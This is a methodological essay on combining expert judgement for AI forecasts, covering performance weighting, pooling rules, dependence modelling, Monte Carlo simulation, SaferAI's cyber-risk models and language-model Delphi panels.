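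Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, did this for the same 33 studies, which each had 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 calibration questions. They tried every possible split, but based their main result on those that used 80% of the questions to set the weights. With ten questions, there are 45 ways to choose eight and test on the other two. They averaged the combined score, calibration times information, over these splits. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of 26 or more wins would be about 0.001. Performance weights did worse in the other seven studies, including one of surgical procedures in San Diego where they did worse at every size of split.

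*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the test to 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions. Performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 42 of the studies, and their combined score was 1.63 times as high on average. All of this gain came from information, because performance weights gave much tighter ranges. They were slightly less well calibrated, with an average calibration score of 0.43 on the held-out questions, compared with 0.54 for equal weights, where perfect calibration would average 0.50. This tradeoff is good for someone setting fishing quotas but less attractive to someone who mainly fears being surprised, as many readers of AI forecasts do.

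The same study measured how far the medians were from the truth. Averaging the experts' medians, the usual shortcut, typically gave an error 1.65 times that of the median from a performance-weighted combination, and 1.46 times that of the median from an equally weighted average of the full distributions. Performance weights therefore reduced the error by a further factor of only about 1.13 (1.65/1.46). Most of the improvement in accuracy came from asking experts for full distributions and averaging those instead of their medians, which requires no calibration questions.

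### The case for equal weights

Colson and Cooke summarise a series of tests whose results were less favourable to the classical model. Robert Clemen, who first asked whether the model works outside its own calibration questions, removed one question at a time, recalculated the weights, and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights performed better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng applied the same method to 28 studies and found a significant advantage for performance weights, then to 40 studies and found none.

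Cooke replies that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights, and he gives the example of a coin. One expert says the chance of heads is 0.8 and another says 0.2. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both experts have predicted the tosses equally well, so they get equal weights and their combined forecast is 0.5, which is correct. If the analyst removes one tail, the expert who favours heads gets four times the weight of the other, and the combined forecast gives the missing tail a probability of only 0.32. Removing a head causes the opposite error. The test always shifts weight towards whoever did worst on the missing question. This is a sound objection to Clemen's test, and holding out a fifth of the questions reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

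There is strong evidence that some experts are consistently better than others at stating their uncertainty. This counters another objection, that differences between experts on a handful of questions are mostly noise, because people get tired or happen to be asked about something they read last week. For each of the 49 panels, Cooke and colleagues built 1,000 artificial ones by randomly reassigning each question's answers among the experts, so that "expert 1" might have Smith's answer to the first question and Jones's to the second. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score exceeded that of 95% of its shuffled versions. If the differences were noise, this should have happened in only two or three. Cooke and colleagues still estimate that there may be no real differences between experts in about a fifth of panels.

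But even if some experts are consistently better than others, a small test may not identify them. In a 2018 study of melting ice sheets, with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights using each of the 560 possible sets of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight in at least one trial, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0% to 100%. They concede that their tests support the method in general, not the particular weights in any one study. Cooke was again assessing his own method. Other groups' programs have given conflicting results, and even the code that Cooke trusts contained minor errors when its author first published results from it.

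Equal weights are also a reasonable choice. Hanea and Nane reviewed 74 of the professional studies in the database that Cooke's group maintains at Delft. Only about 7% of the combined forecasts scored below 0.05 for calibration, and a third of those forecasts used equal weights. Among 322 individual experts in the older studies, 73% scored below 0.05. Combining experts by almost any sensible rule seems to improve calibration more than choosing the best rule does. Hanea and Nane recommend equal weights when every expert on a panel is very poorly calibrated, since performance weights may then give all the weight to the least poorly calibrated expert.

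Weights that are easier to obtain have not worked well. According to research that Colson and Cooke cite, experts' ratings of one another reflect years of experience and publication records but not performance. Weights based on scientific citations can produce badly calibrated combined answers.

### Ways of pooling

Whatever the weights, the analyst still has to decide what to average. Suppose one expert's 90% range for the arrival of some AI capability is 2028–2032, another's is 2045–2055, and both beliefs follow bell curves centred on 2030 and 2050. With equal weights, three common rules give very different forecasts:

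| What the analyst averages | 5% quantile | Median | 95% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities (arithmetic mean) | 2028.4 | 2035.7 | 2053.9 |
| Quantiles | 2036.5 | 2040.0 | 2043.5 |
| Probability densities (geometric mean) | 2030.1 | 2032.8 | 2035.4 |

Averaging the two experts' probabilities, which statisticians call a linear pool, preserves their disagreement by giving a distribution with two peaks, one around 2030 and the other around 2050. The median falls in the low-probability gap between the peaks, so an analyst who publishes only the median will report a year that neither expert considers likely.

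Averaging the quantiles gives a single peak at 2040, with 90% of the probability between the middle of 2036 and the middle of 2043. The linear pool gives that period less than 1%, because both experts think the capability is very unlikely to arrive then. Neither expert has said anything to justify such a narrow range. Averaging quantiles also fails if an expert gives a 10% chance that the capability never arrives, because that expert has no 95% quantile to average.

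Many people average quantiles without realising that they have chosen a rule, since it is natural to put everyone's answers in a spreadsheet and average each column. Some statisticians recommend the method. Kenneth Lichtendahl and colleagues argue that linear pools are too wide and that averaged quantiles concentrate more of the distribution around the median. In the 33 studies, averaged quantiles were nearly always more informative than an equal linear pool but were often poorly calibrated. Colson and Cooke report that they failed the 5% test of calibration in 18 studies and a 0.1% test in nine. The lowest calibration score for an equal linear pool was 0.04.

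Averaging experts' medians also distorts estimates of lopsided quantities, which costs usually are. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) gives an example in which one expert's median is 1, another's is 9, and both distributions have a long upper tail of the same shape on a logarithmic scale. The average of the medians is 5, but the median of the pooled distribution is 3. In a study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of their medians was 533, while the median of the pooled distribution was close to 200.

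A geometric mean multiplies the experts' densities and takes a root, which concentrates the result where their beliefs overlap. In the table, the result is close to the forecast of the expert with the narrower range, because that expert gives the 2040s almost no probability, while the other considers the early 2030s less unlikely than that. This works well if confident experts are right to be confident. Most experts in the validation studies were overconfident, so the rule is risky for an untested panel.

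For a single event, the geometric rule becomes the geometric mean of odds. Suppose two experts give probabilities of 10% and 50% that a system will reach a one-week time horizon by some date. The arithmetic mean is 30%. The corresponding odds are 1/9 and 1, and their geometric mean is 1/3, which is a probability of 25%. The gap between the two methods grows when a forecast is close to 0% or 100%. For probabilities of 0.1% and 50%, the arithmetic mean is about 25% and the geometric mean of odds gives about 3%. If any expert gives a probability of zero, the geometric result is zero regardless of the other forecasts.

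The main theoretical argument for the geometric rule is that it gives the same answer whether new evidence arrives before or after pooling. Suppose both experts agree that a new result should triple the odds. Their probabilities rise from 10% to 25% and from 50% to 75%, and the geometric pool of the new figures is 50%. Tripling the odds of the old pool, 25%, also gives 50%. The linear pool, which takes the arithmetic mean of the probabilities, gives 50% if the experts update before pooling and 56% if the pool is updated afterward. However, the linear pool's probability for the 2030s always equals the sum of its probabilities for the ten separate years, while a geometric pool can change when the analyst divides the decade into finer categories. A forecast of a date involves many years, so the linear pool is the safer default here. The geometric mean of odds makes more sense for a yes-or-no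 question on which the experts have different evidence and a good record.

### Reanalysing the AI Impacts survey

The 2023 AI Impacts survey shows how much such choices affect a well-known forecast. Grace and colleagues averaged the respondents' fitted curves, which is an equal linear pool. Tom Adamczewski reanalysed the data in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024) and questioned each step of the original analysis.

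Curve fitting mattered least. Grace and colleagues had used gamma distributions. These curves have only two adjustable numbers, so they often cannot pass through all three of a respondent's points. Adamczewski used flexible curves that match the points exactly, and the combined forecast changed little.

For pooling, he preferred the median of the respondents' curves to the mean, though he was unsure which was better. With the median, the analyst gets the same curve by taking the middle probability for each year or the middle year for each probability, so there is no need to choose between averaging probabilities and averaging quantiles. The drawback is that the median can hide the views of a large minority, which a government deciding whether to prepare would want to know. If 40% of respondents give a 90% chance of some event by 2035 and the other 60% give it 5%, the mean is 39% and the median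 is 5%.

He also combined the question about machines outperforming people at every task with the one about the full automation of labour. Journalists and researchers had mostly quoted the earlier of the two medians, 2047. Any sensible combination has a median between the two, so the combined date is later than the one usually quoted. Combining them is reasonable if both questions were meant to measure the same thing, but the result is a forecast for a question that no respondent was asked.

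Adamczewski's change to the display may be the most useful, though none of his changes makes the respondents more accurate. Earlier charts drew the average curve over a random sample of individual ones. He shaded the area that contains the middle half of the respondents' curves, so readers can see how widely the researchers disagree. A single line would suggest that the profession has one view, even though many of its members would reject any particular date.

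### Calibration questions for an AI panel

Good calibration questions for AI are hard to write. General-knowledge questions are unsuitable because early research found that specialists did no better on them than anyone else, and that their scores did not predict how they did in their own field. Hanea and Nane rank highest the questions that ask for predictions in exactly the experts' field and will resolve soon after the elicitation. They rank questions about the field's recent past, or predictions in a neighbouring field, second. The format should match the target questions, so experts who will give quantiles for a date or a cost should practise on continuous quantities.

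For a panel on timelines, an analyst could ask:

- What 50% time horizon will METR first publish for the next flagship model from a named developer?
- What will be the highest verified score on a named benchmark three months from today?
- How much will a named cloud company report in capital spending for the current quarter?

For a panel on the cost of safety evaluations:

- In a human baseline that an evaluator has finished but not yet published, what was the median time that people took on the tasks they completed?
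- What was the total computing bill for running a named set of cyber tests on a named model?
- In a past evaluation, what percentage of the grades given by an AI system did human reviewers overturn?

The last three questions need an evaluator willing to share private records, and the analyst has to exclude any expert who has seen those records. The benchmark question is usable only while the best scores are still below the test's maximum. A panel covering both targets should answer a balanced set of questions or, better, be split in two, because someone who can predict benchmark scores may know nothing about contractors' rates.

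The calibration formula also assumes that the questions are independent, which is hard to arrange in AI. If an unexpectedly strong model comes out in the month after the elicitation, an expert may be wrong about the time horizon, the benchmark score and several similar questions, and the formula will count that one surprise as several separate errors. Ten such questions carry perhaps as much information as three or four unrelated ones. It helps to spread the questions over different drivers, developers and quarters, and to include some about the recent past.

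AI forecasters already use a crude form of performance weighting when they recruit superforecasters. Colson and Cooke note that the tournament that gave rise to the term in effect gave zero weight to 98% of its participants. It tested forecasters on current events, which by Hanea and Nane's ranking is at best a neighbouring subject to forecasting time horizons or the price of a human baseline. Success on questions that resolve within months may also be weak evidence of skill at forecasting decades ahead, whatever the subject.

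An analyst with 15 or more reasonably independent questions should calculate both sets of weights and publish both results. Colson and Cooke suggest that if performance weights do better than equal weights on the questions used to set them but worse on held-out questions, the analyst might use equal weights for that study. With fewer questions, or with questions that all follow one trend, an equal linear pool is easier to defend, but the scores are still worth publishing so that readers can see how the experts did.

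## How interacting drivers are modelled and simulated

Once the analyst has a distribution for each driver, they combine the distributions into a forecast of the target. For example, the yearly cost of human baselines is the number of attempts people make at the tasks, times the hours per attempt, times the pay per hour. Multiplying the three medians gives one figure with no range. Multiplying the three 5% quantiles, and then the three 95% quantiles, gives a range that is too wide unless all three drivers always rise and fall together. If they are unrelated, a high value of one will often coincide with a low value of another. So the analyst needs to know how the drivers depend on each other as well as how uncertain each one is.

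### When splitting a target helps

An expert who estimates the total directly has to do this whole calculation in her head, and she may know only part of it. Splitting the estimate lets a recruiter judge what specialists charge and an engineer judge how long the tasks take. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), written at the AI risk organisation SaferAI, Murray, Barrett and colleagues add that a split model shows which part affects the result most and where more research would reduce the uncertainty most.

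Errors in different drivers also partly cancel if they are unrelated. If estimates of three drivers are each typically off by a factor of two, their product is typically off by a factor of about 3.3 (2 to the power √3). Splitting the forecast into drivers is then worthwhile if a direct estimate would be off by more than that. But errors are often related. If an expert puts every driver 20% too low, the product is 49% too low with three drivers and 74% too low with six.

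Splitting can add error in other ways. Someone who has run several evaluations knows roughly what they cost in the end, including surprises such as a contractor quitting or a week of regrading. A list of cost items written in advance will leave some of these out. Murray and colleagues also warn that experts may picture different mechanisms when they estimate narrow parts. One may picture ten long tasks graded by hand, and another two hundred short tasks graded by machine. Combining the second expert's number of tasks with the first expert's grading time gives the cost of a test that neither expert pictured.

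Their rule is to keep splitting until an expert can estimate each part, but to stop where data exist for a whole and not for its parts. So an evaluator with invoices for past baselines should start from those. They also leave out any step whose failure an earlier step already covers, since including it would count that failure twice.

An analyst who assumes that budget items are independent can make a forecast look more precise just by dividing the budget into more lines. For example, a budget might have ten items of $100,000, each with a 90% range of plus or minus 50%. If the analyst treats them as independent, the total of $1 million has a range of only about plus or minus 16%. If every pair correlates at 0.5, the range is plus or minus 37%.

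### Causal graphs and Bayesian networks

A causal graph shows which quantities influence which others. Each quantity is a node, and an arrow runs from a cause, called a parent, to its effect. In a graph of testing costs, arrows might run from the speed of AI progress to the length of test tasks and to specialists' pay, and from both of those to the cost of a baseline. A Bayesian network is such a graph in which the analyst also specifies, for every node, how likely its values are given each combination of its parents' values.

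Missing arrows save a lot of work. Ten yes-or-no events have 1,024 possible combinations, so describing them without a graph takes 1,023 probabilities. If no event has more than two parents, 35 are enough. But the number rises quickly when one node has many parents. For a yes-or-no event, the experts have to supply this many probabilities:

| Number of parents | Each parent has two values | Each parent has five values |
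|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 25 |
| 3 | 8 | 125 |
| 5 | 32 | 3,125 |

Nobody will answer 125 careful questions about one node, so analysts use shortcuts. If any one of several causes can produce an event by itself, they can use a "noisy OR" gate, which needs only one probability per cause. Let *p*ⱼ be the probability that cause *j*, acting alone, produces the event. Then

P(event) = 1 − Π(1 − *p*ⱼ),

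where the product runs over the causes that are present. Suppose an evaluator may have to replace a test because AI systems have reached its maximum score (0.6), because its questions have leaked into training data (0.3), or because a regulator wants something different (0.2). If all three happen, the probability of replacement is 1 − 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 0.78. Three answers have replaced a table of eight. The price is an assumption that the causes work independently. A full version also includes a "leak" term for causes that nobody listed, which Murray and colleagues set to zero to keep their first models simple.

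Older engineering methods use fault trees, which trace an unwanted outcome back to its possible causes, and event trees, which trace a trigger forward to its possible consequences. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) review both alongside Bayesian networks and describe how to adapt them to AI. Murray and colleagues preferred a network because trees are worse at representing a cause that several branches share, as is usual when one driver is AI capability.

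The arrows in a Bayesian network cannot form a loop, but testing costs and automation affect each other. Expensive testing encourages evaluators to automate the grading, which makes testing cheaper. The usual solution is to give each year its own nodes, so that the cost in 2027 affects automation in 2028, which affects the cost in 2028. Each added year means more numbers to estimate.

### Asking how drivers move together

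Five drivers form ten pairs that might be correlated, and ten drivers form 45. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, reports that most current models of AI risk assume independence and that this is rarely justified. For example, an AI system that is good at one step of a complicated job is usually good at the others too.

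An analyst can estimate the dependence between two drivers by asking conditional questions. For example, the analyst can ask an expert to suppose that baseline attempts take as long as her 95% quantile, then ask for her new median for hourly pay. If her median doesn't change, she considers the two unrelated. If the relationship follows a bell curve and the correlation is 0.5, her new median should be her original 79% quantile. An easier question is how likely pay is to be above its median if attempts take longer than their median. An answer of *p* corresponds to a correlation of sin(π(*p* − ½)), so 50% means no correlation and 67% means about 0.5.

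The analyst can also ask for a rank correlation, which compares the order of the outcomes on two drivers and runs from 1 when the orders match to −1 when one is the reverse of the other. It is the same whether the analyst measures cost in dollars or on a logarithmic scale. A copula then joins the drivers by specifying how their percentiles move together, and leaves each driver's distribution unchanged. With the most common type, the analyst's software draws correlated values from bell curves, converts each to a percentile, and looks up the matching driver's value at that percentile.

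The correlations have to be consistent with one another. If task length correlates with pay at 0.9, and pay correlates with grading time at 0.9, then task length and grading time must correlate at 0.62 or more. Experts who estimate each pair separately can easily break this rule. The choice of copula also affects how often drivers reach extreme values together. With the commonly used Gaussian copula and a correlation of 0.5, two drivers both exceed their 95% quantiles about 1.2% of the time, compared with 0.25% if they are independent. Some other copulas with the same overall correlation make joint extremes more likely, and there is hardly any data to show which copula is right for AI.

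With shared scenarios, experts don't have to estimate correlations directly. The analyst describes a few scenarios, such as one in which the growth of time horizons slows sharply and one in which it speeds up. Experts give a probability for each scenario and then estimate every driver within it. The drivers are correlated in the combined forecast because they all change with the scenario. With two equally likely scenarios, the correlation is 0.5 if half of each driver's variance comes from the difference between the scenarios. Shared scenarios seem the best default for a small panel, since people find it easier to imagine a fast-moving world than to choose between correlations of 0.4 and 0.6.

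Good forecasters are not necessarily good at judging how quantities depend on each other. The calibration score in Cooke's classical model checks each quantity separately, so an expert could pass it while being badly wrong about which quantities rise together. An analyst can test this skill by asking about past evaluations, such as how often the tests with above-average task lengths also had above-average pay. Asking about the same pair in two ways takes less work and at least shows whether an expert has a stable opinion.

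### Running the simulation

In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws many possible sets of driver values and calculates the outcome of each. For the baseline example, the procedure is:

1. Fit a distribution to each driver. A lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, suits quantities that can't be negative and have a long upper tail. Its spread, σ, is the natural logarithm of the 95% quantile divided by the 5% quantile, all divided by 3.29.
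2. Draw one value for every driver at once, using the scenarios or copula so that related drivers move together.
3. Multiply the three values to get a yearly cost.
4. Repeat 10,000 times and sort the results. The 500th from the bottom and the 500th from the top mark the 90% range.

Suppose the medians are 100 attempts, 10 hours and $100 per hour, so the median cost is $100,000. Each driver has a 90% range in which the top is ten times the bottom. For attempt length, that is about 3.2 to 32 hours. If every pair of drivers has a correlation of ρ on the log scale, the top of the cost range is 10 to the power √(3 + 6ρ) times the bottom:

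| Correlation of each pair | 90% range of cost | Top divided by bottom | Mean cost | Chance of exceeding $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $14,000 to $730,000 | 54 | $210,000 | 3% |
| 0.5 | $6,000 to $1.7 million | 280 | $430,000 | 9% |
| 1 | $3,200 to $3.2 million | 1,000 | $910,000 | 14% |

The median is $100,000 in every row, but a correlation of 0.5 doubles the mean and triples the chance of a million-dollar bill. A moderately strong common cause is enough to produce that correlation. If the speed of AI progress accounts for half of the variance in each driver's logarithm, and the other half is specific to that driver, every pair correlates at 0.5.

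The result is also sensitive to small differences in experts' answers. An expert who gives a 60%, 67% or 75% chance that one driver is above its median when the other is above its own implies a correlation of about 0.31, 0.5 or 0.71. If all pairs of drivers have the same correlation, the corresponding cost ranges are 160-fold, 280-fold and 490-fold. Few people can reliably tell 67% from 75%, so the analyst should run the simulation with several correlations and publish all the results.

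Dependence between drivers doesn't always widen the range. For example, evaluators with a fixed budget may use fewer attempts when the tasks get longer. If attempt length correlates at 0.5 with pay and at −0.5 with the number of attempts, and pay and the number of attempts are uncorrelated, the two effects cancel and the range is 54-fold, the same as when all three are independent.

This example is simple enough to solve with a formula. Simulation becomes necessary when the model contains rules, such as one that has evaluators switch from timing people to estimating task lengths once tasks exceed forty hours. With 10,000 draws, a true probability of 9% will usually come out between 8.4% and 9.6%. More draws would reduce this noise, but they can't correct an expert's bad estimate.

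The stage at which the analyst combines the experts' estimates also matters. For example, one of two experts might give values for all three drivers that are four times as high as the other's. If the analyst pools each driver separately and then draws from the three pools independently, three quarters of the draws will mix the two experts' beliefs. Murray and colleagues instead pick one expert at random for each draw and take every driver's value from that expert. Each driver's distribution is still the equal linear pool, but the simulation preserves any tendency for experts who expect long tasks to also expect high pay. An analyst with performance weights can pick experts in proportion to their weights. This method works only if the same people estimate every driver, so an analyst with separate panels for hours and pay needs shared scenarios.

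### Finding the driver that matters most

After the simulation, the analyst tests how much each driver contributes to the uncertainty. The crude method is to hold one driver at its median and let the others vary. In the example with correlations of 0.5, holding the length of an attempt at its median narrows the cost range from 280-fold to 54-fold. Learning the true length would narrow the range further, to 26-fold, because it would also be evidence about pay and the number of attempts. The crude method therefore understates the value of measuring a driver that is correlated with the others.

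In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied two more general tests to SaferAI's models. Borgonovo's delta measures how much the distribution of the total changes, on average, when the analyst learns the value of one factor. They found that no single factor explained most of the uncertainty. Shapley values divide a change in the total among the factors that caused it. When a model multiplies its factors, each factor's share on the log scale is the logarithm of its own growth. If task length quadruples, pay doubles and nothing else changes, the cost rises eightfold, and task length accounts for two thirds of the rise on that scale.

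These tests measure different things. Task length could account for most of the growth in cost even if everyone agreed on how fast task length would grow. More research on it would then hardly narrow the forecast.

### MTAIR and the trouble with terms

The Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) project drew a graph of the debate over whether advanced AI will cause a catastrophe. Its nodes are the main hypotheses and points of disagreement, its arrows show how they affect one another, and its outputs are the likelihoods of various kinds of failure. In principle, the researchers could have asked experts to correct the graph, collected a probability distribution for each node, and run a simulation.

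They decided it was too early for that. Asking when high-level machine intelligence will arrive is of little use if respondents mean different things by it or think the concept makes no sense. Some disagreements were about numbers, such as the year a capability would appear. Others were about the structure of the graph. If two people disagree about which arrows exist, averaging their answers doesn't produce a forecast that either would recognise.

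The researchers started with pile sorting, a technique from anthropology. They gave participants cards with terms from AI safety and asked them to group the cards in whatever way seemed useful, explaining their reasons as they went. Participants could add missing terms or duplicate a card that belonged in two groups. The researchers planned to compare the groupings to find where people understood the subject differently. When they described the method, they had tried it only among themselves and hadn't found a way to summarise the results other than discussing them at length.

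They also found it hard to decide who counted as an expert, because defining a term might call for an AI safety specialist while estimating its probability might call for a generalist forecaster. To allow for mistakes in the exercise as a whole, they proposed adding "meta-uncertainties" to the model, such as how reliable long-term forecasts are and whether the graph itself is right. This is sensible, but someone still has to choose how much these should widen the final forecast, and it is hard to see what data could guide that choice.

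MTAIR's difficulties are partly due to its subject. The cost of a human baseline is easier to model because its components are clearer and some past invoices are available. But an analyst forecasting AI capabilities faces the same problem as MTAIR whenever experts disagree about what drives progress. In one of the project's examples, an expert's forecast of hardware progress depends on whether AI speeds up economic growth before the milestone arrives. An answer like that means the graph needs another arrow, which the analyst would not learn from a questionnaire that only accepts numbers.

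### SaferAI's six steps

SaferAI's researchers did collect the numbers. Their method estimates the yearly economic damage from the misuse of AI in cyberattacks, and has six steps:

1. Choose a set of representative scenarios.
2. Split each scenario into the number of people who might attempt it, how often each tries, the chance of success, and the damage if they succeed.
3. Estimate each factor for a world without useful AI.
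4. Choose a measurable sign of AI capability, such as a benchmark.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change at different levels of that capability.
6. Simulate the total.

The fifth step uses shared scenarios. The researchers ranked a benchmark's tasks by difficulty and picked about five. For each one, they asked the experts to imagine an AI system that could reliably solve that task and all easier ones, but usually failed at harder ones. Since every factor depends on capability, the simulated factors rise together as AI improves. Real systems don't always solve tasks in order of difficulty, so the researchers can only approximately match an actual system to a scenario.

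Murray, Quarks and colleagues built nine such models, but had human experts estimate the effect of AI for only one of them. They approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. The model had ten factors and five capability levels, so each expert had to give 50 best guesses with ranges and reasons, in two rounds under the IDEA protocol. According to the methodology paper, one model can take up to a month of part-time work. To save effort, the researchers didn't ask about any step that had at least an 85% chance of success without AI.

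For the simulation, they treated each best guess as the most likely value and fitted a curve with upper and lower limits. They used a beta distribution, which lies between 0 and 1, for probabilities. For other quantities they used a PERT distribution, whose mean is (*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6, where *a* and *b* are the limits and *m* is the most likely value. For example, a curve for a duration that runs from 2 to 20 hours, with 5 most likely, has a mean of 7 hours.

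Some answers suggest that the experts had difficulty with the questions. One expert gave a figure a third of the no-AI estimate, apparently overlooking it, and another gave identical answers at all five levels. The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average, as people who took the disagreement seriously might. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across the nine experts, with a mean of 0.38. These results suggest that some experts chose their ranges more thoughtfully than others, but they don't measure calibration, since the whole group could be wrong.

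The researchers also tested whether a specialist reviewing one of their models would notice false probabilities. They falsified three of the twelve, along with the reasons given for them, and he objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but it comes from only one reviewer.

The model leaves out several kinds of dependence. The number of people who attempt something should rise with its chance of success, but the model treats the two as unrelated once capability is fixed. Experts also estimated each step's chance of success assuming the previous step had succeeded. Multiplying these estimates is correct only if success at the previous step implies success at all earlier ones. The researchers considered copulas and common causes such as skill, but left them out of the cyber models for simplicity.

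The ranges in the results describe uncertainty about average yearly damage, which is narrower than uncertainty about the damage in any particular year. Even if everyone knew that a damaging event happened once a decade on average, most years would have none and an occasional year might have two. An analyst can include this variation with a nested simulation, which draws the average rate first and then the events of one year. Murray and colleagues omitted this step, and they expect their method to underestimate risks where rare disasters cause much of the harm. They advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

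### Many narrow estimates or one direct estimate

A critic of SaferAI's work asked its researchers whether their modelling was better than describing an AI system to experts in detail and asking them to estimate the total yearly damage. Experts who answer directly can consider factors the model leaves out, such as attackers flocking to a profitable method or defenders responding to their losses. They may also learn less about a system from benchmark scores than from a full description.

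The researchers replied that experts in their workshops found narrow questions easier to reason about and agreed on them more readily. Two experts answering a broad question may give different numbers because they imagined different events, without anyone realising it. The researchers also cited three studies from 1988 to 1996, listed in a standard textbook, in which splitting a quantity into parts led to better estimates than asking for it whole. But they conceded that these studies are old and may not apply to models like theirs, and that the benefit of better narrow answers might be lost when the model combines them.

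If only the total matters, the critic's argument is stronger. Experts' finding a question easy is weak evidence that they answer it well, and the missing dependencies are a serious problem. The researchers' strongest point is that they also want to know which factor contributes most, so that defenders can decide where to spend money. A single direct estimate can't show that. Evaluators trying to reduce the cost of testing need the same breakdown.

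At the coarser level, Halstead and Righetti's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2025) reports a small group of experts' estimates of total expected damage per year, and cautions that they are highly uncertain. Comparing these totals with SaferAI's would not settle the argument, because the experts and scenarios were different. Jackson and colleagues report that workshop participants doubted that current data justify very detailed models, which can give a false sense of accuracy.

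SaferAI's researchers would like to collect direct estimates as well as driver estimates and use the direct ones to check the model, but say they have lacked the time and money. For the cost of safety evaluations, this would take one extra question asking experts to estimate the total directly. The analyst should ask it before showing the experts any simulated total, because otherwise they will anchor on that total. If an expert's direct estimate is three times what her driver estimates imply, she can look for a missing or exaggerated cost and then decide which estimate to change.

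Evaluators could also compare the two approaches using past bills. For each finished evaluation, a randomly chosen half of a panel would estimate the total cost, and the other half would estimate the cost of each part. After a dozen such comparisons, the analyst would have some idea which approach was more accurate, at least for the kind of testing that evaluators have already paid for.

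## Language models in place of human experts

A three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months, and the specialists may charge several hundred dollars an hour. SaferAI's nine cyber models together needed thousands of estimates, and few people understood both computer crime and what AI adds to it well enough to supply them. SaferAI's human panel covered only one of the nine models. AI also changes so fast that a panel's answers may soon be out of date, and there is rarely money to reconvene the panel.

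Some analysts have therefore put the same questions to large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) automated the whole procedure, including the facilitator's role, in *Scalable Delphi*. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to repeat SaferAI's ransomware study in about eleven minutes, for $10.94 in fees. At that price, an analyst could accept somewhat less accuracy than a human panel offers, but would need to know how much accuracy is lost.

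### A panel of personas

Scalable Delphi follows the usual order of a Delphi study:

1. The analyst writes down the quantity, the assumptions and the evidence.
2. Software starts five copies of one language model and gives each a persona. For ransomware, these included a malware analyst from an antivirus laboratory, a former intelligence officer and a compliance officer.
3. Each copy separately produces an estimate, a plausible range and a written rationale.
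4. Another copy acts as mediator. It summarises the estimates and the main arguments for higher and lower values, without saying which expert made them or recommending a figure.
5. Each expert copy reads the summary, then revises or confirms its estimate.
6. The software combines the final estimates, using the mean, the median or an equal linear pool, depending on the type of quantity.

Expert *j*'s estimate in round *r* is *M*(*Q*, *E*, π*ⱼ*, *F*), where *M* is the language model, *Q* the question, *E* the evidence, π*ⱼ* the persona and *F* the summary of the previous round. All five experts share *M*, *Q* and *E*, and *F* is empty in the first round, so their first estimates can differ only because of their personas and some randomness in how the model generates text.

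### Testing estimates of things nobody can observe

Many quantities in a risk model have no observable true value. For example, nobody can watch a thousand criminal groups attack the same hospital with the same AI system and count the successes. Lorenz and Fritz therefore set two tests that any reliable method should pass. The language model's estimates had to be accurate for similar quantities with known values, and they had to improve when the language model received relevant evidence.

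The accuracy test used three benchmarks of hacking skill, whose publishers report how often each AI agent succeeds. Panels of language models received descriptions of the agents and all but one of their success rates, then estimated the missing rate. Panels built from GPT-5.1 and from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 missed by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, depending on the benchmark, and their estimates correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98. Guessing the average of the other agents' rates would have missed by 12 to 20 points.

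This is a good result, but the task is fairly easy for anyone who knows the rough order of recent models. In one case, a simulated expert estimated a score of about 30% for GPT-4o by placing it between an agent that had scored 22.5% and one that had scored 38%.

Lorenz and Fritz also checked calibration by grouping similar predictions and comparing each group's average with the actual average. The typical gap was 1.6 to 4.1 points. On two of the benchmarks, each success rate came from only 40 tasks, so even a perfectly calibrated panel could easily have shown gaps that large. On the third, CyberGym, each rate came from 1,507 tasks, and chance could explain only about 0.6 points. The CyberGym gaps were 2.2 and 2.6 points, which shows a small but real miscalibration.

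The ranges were much less reliable than the point estimates, containing the true value in 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. The simulated experts did not attach a probability to their ranges, so this isn't strictly a calibration failure, but Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating the ranges as confidence intervals. This is a serious limitation for forecasting, because a Monte Carlo simulation depends on each driver's range as much as its midpoint.

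For the evidence test, they replaced the agents' names with letters and hid the benchmark's identity. The correlation between the panel's estimates and the true rates fell to −0.22 on Cybench and −0.40 on CyberGym. Negative correlations are expected here because hiding a high score lowers the average of the remaining scores, and a panel with no other information will guess near that average. Restoring all the descriptions raised the correlations to 0.97 and 0.92. Most of the gain came from the agents' names, while the benchmark description alone hardly helped.

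### Agreement with human panels

Lorenz and Fritz also repeated three studies that had used human experts. In one, two panels had estimated an attacker's chance of developing malware with help from increasingly capable AI systems. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from the first panel's by 5 points on average, and Claude Opus 4.1's by 12.8. But the two panels differed by 16.6 points, so being close to one of them is weak evidence of accuracy.

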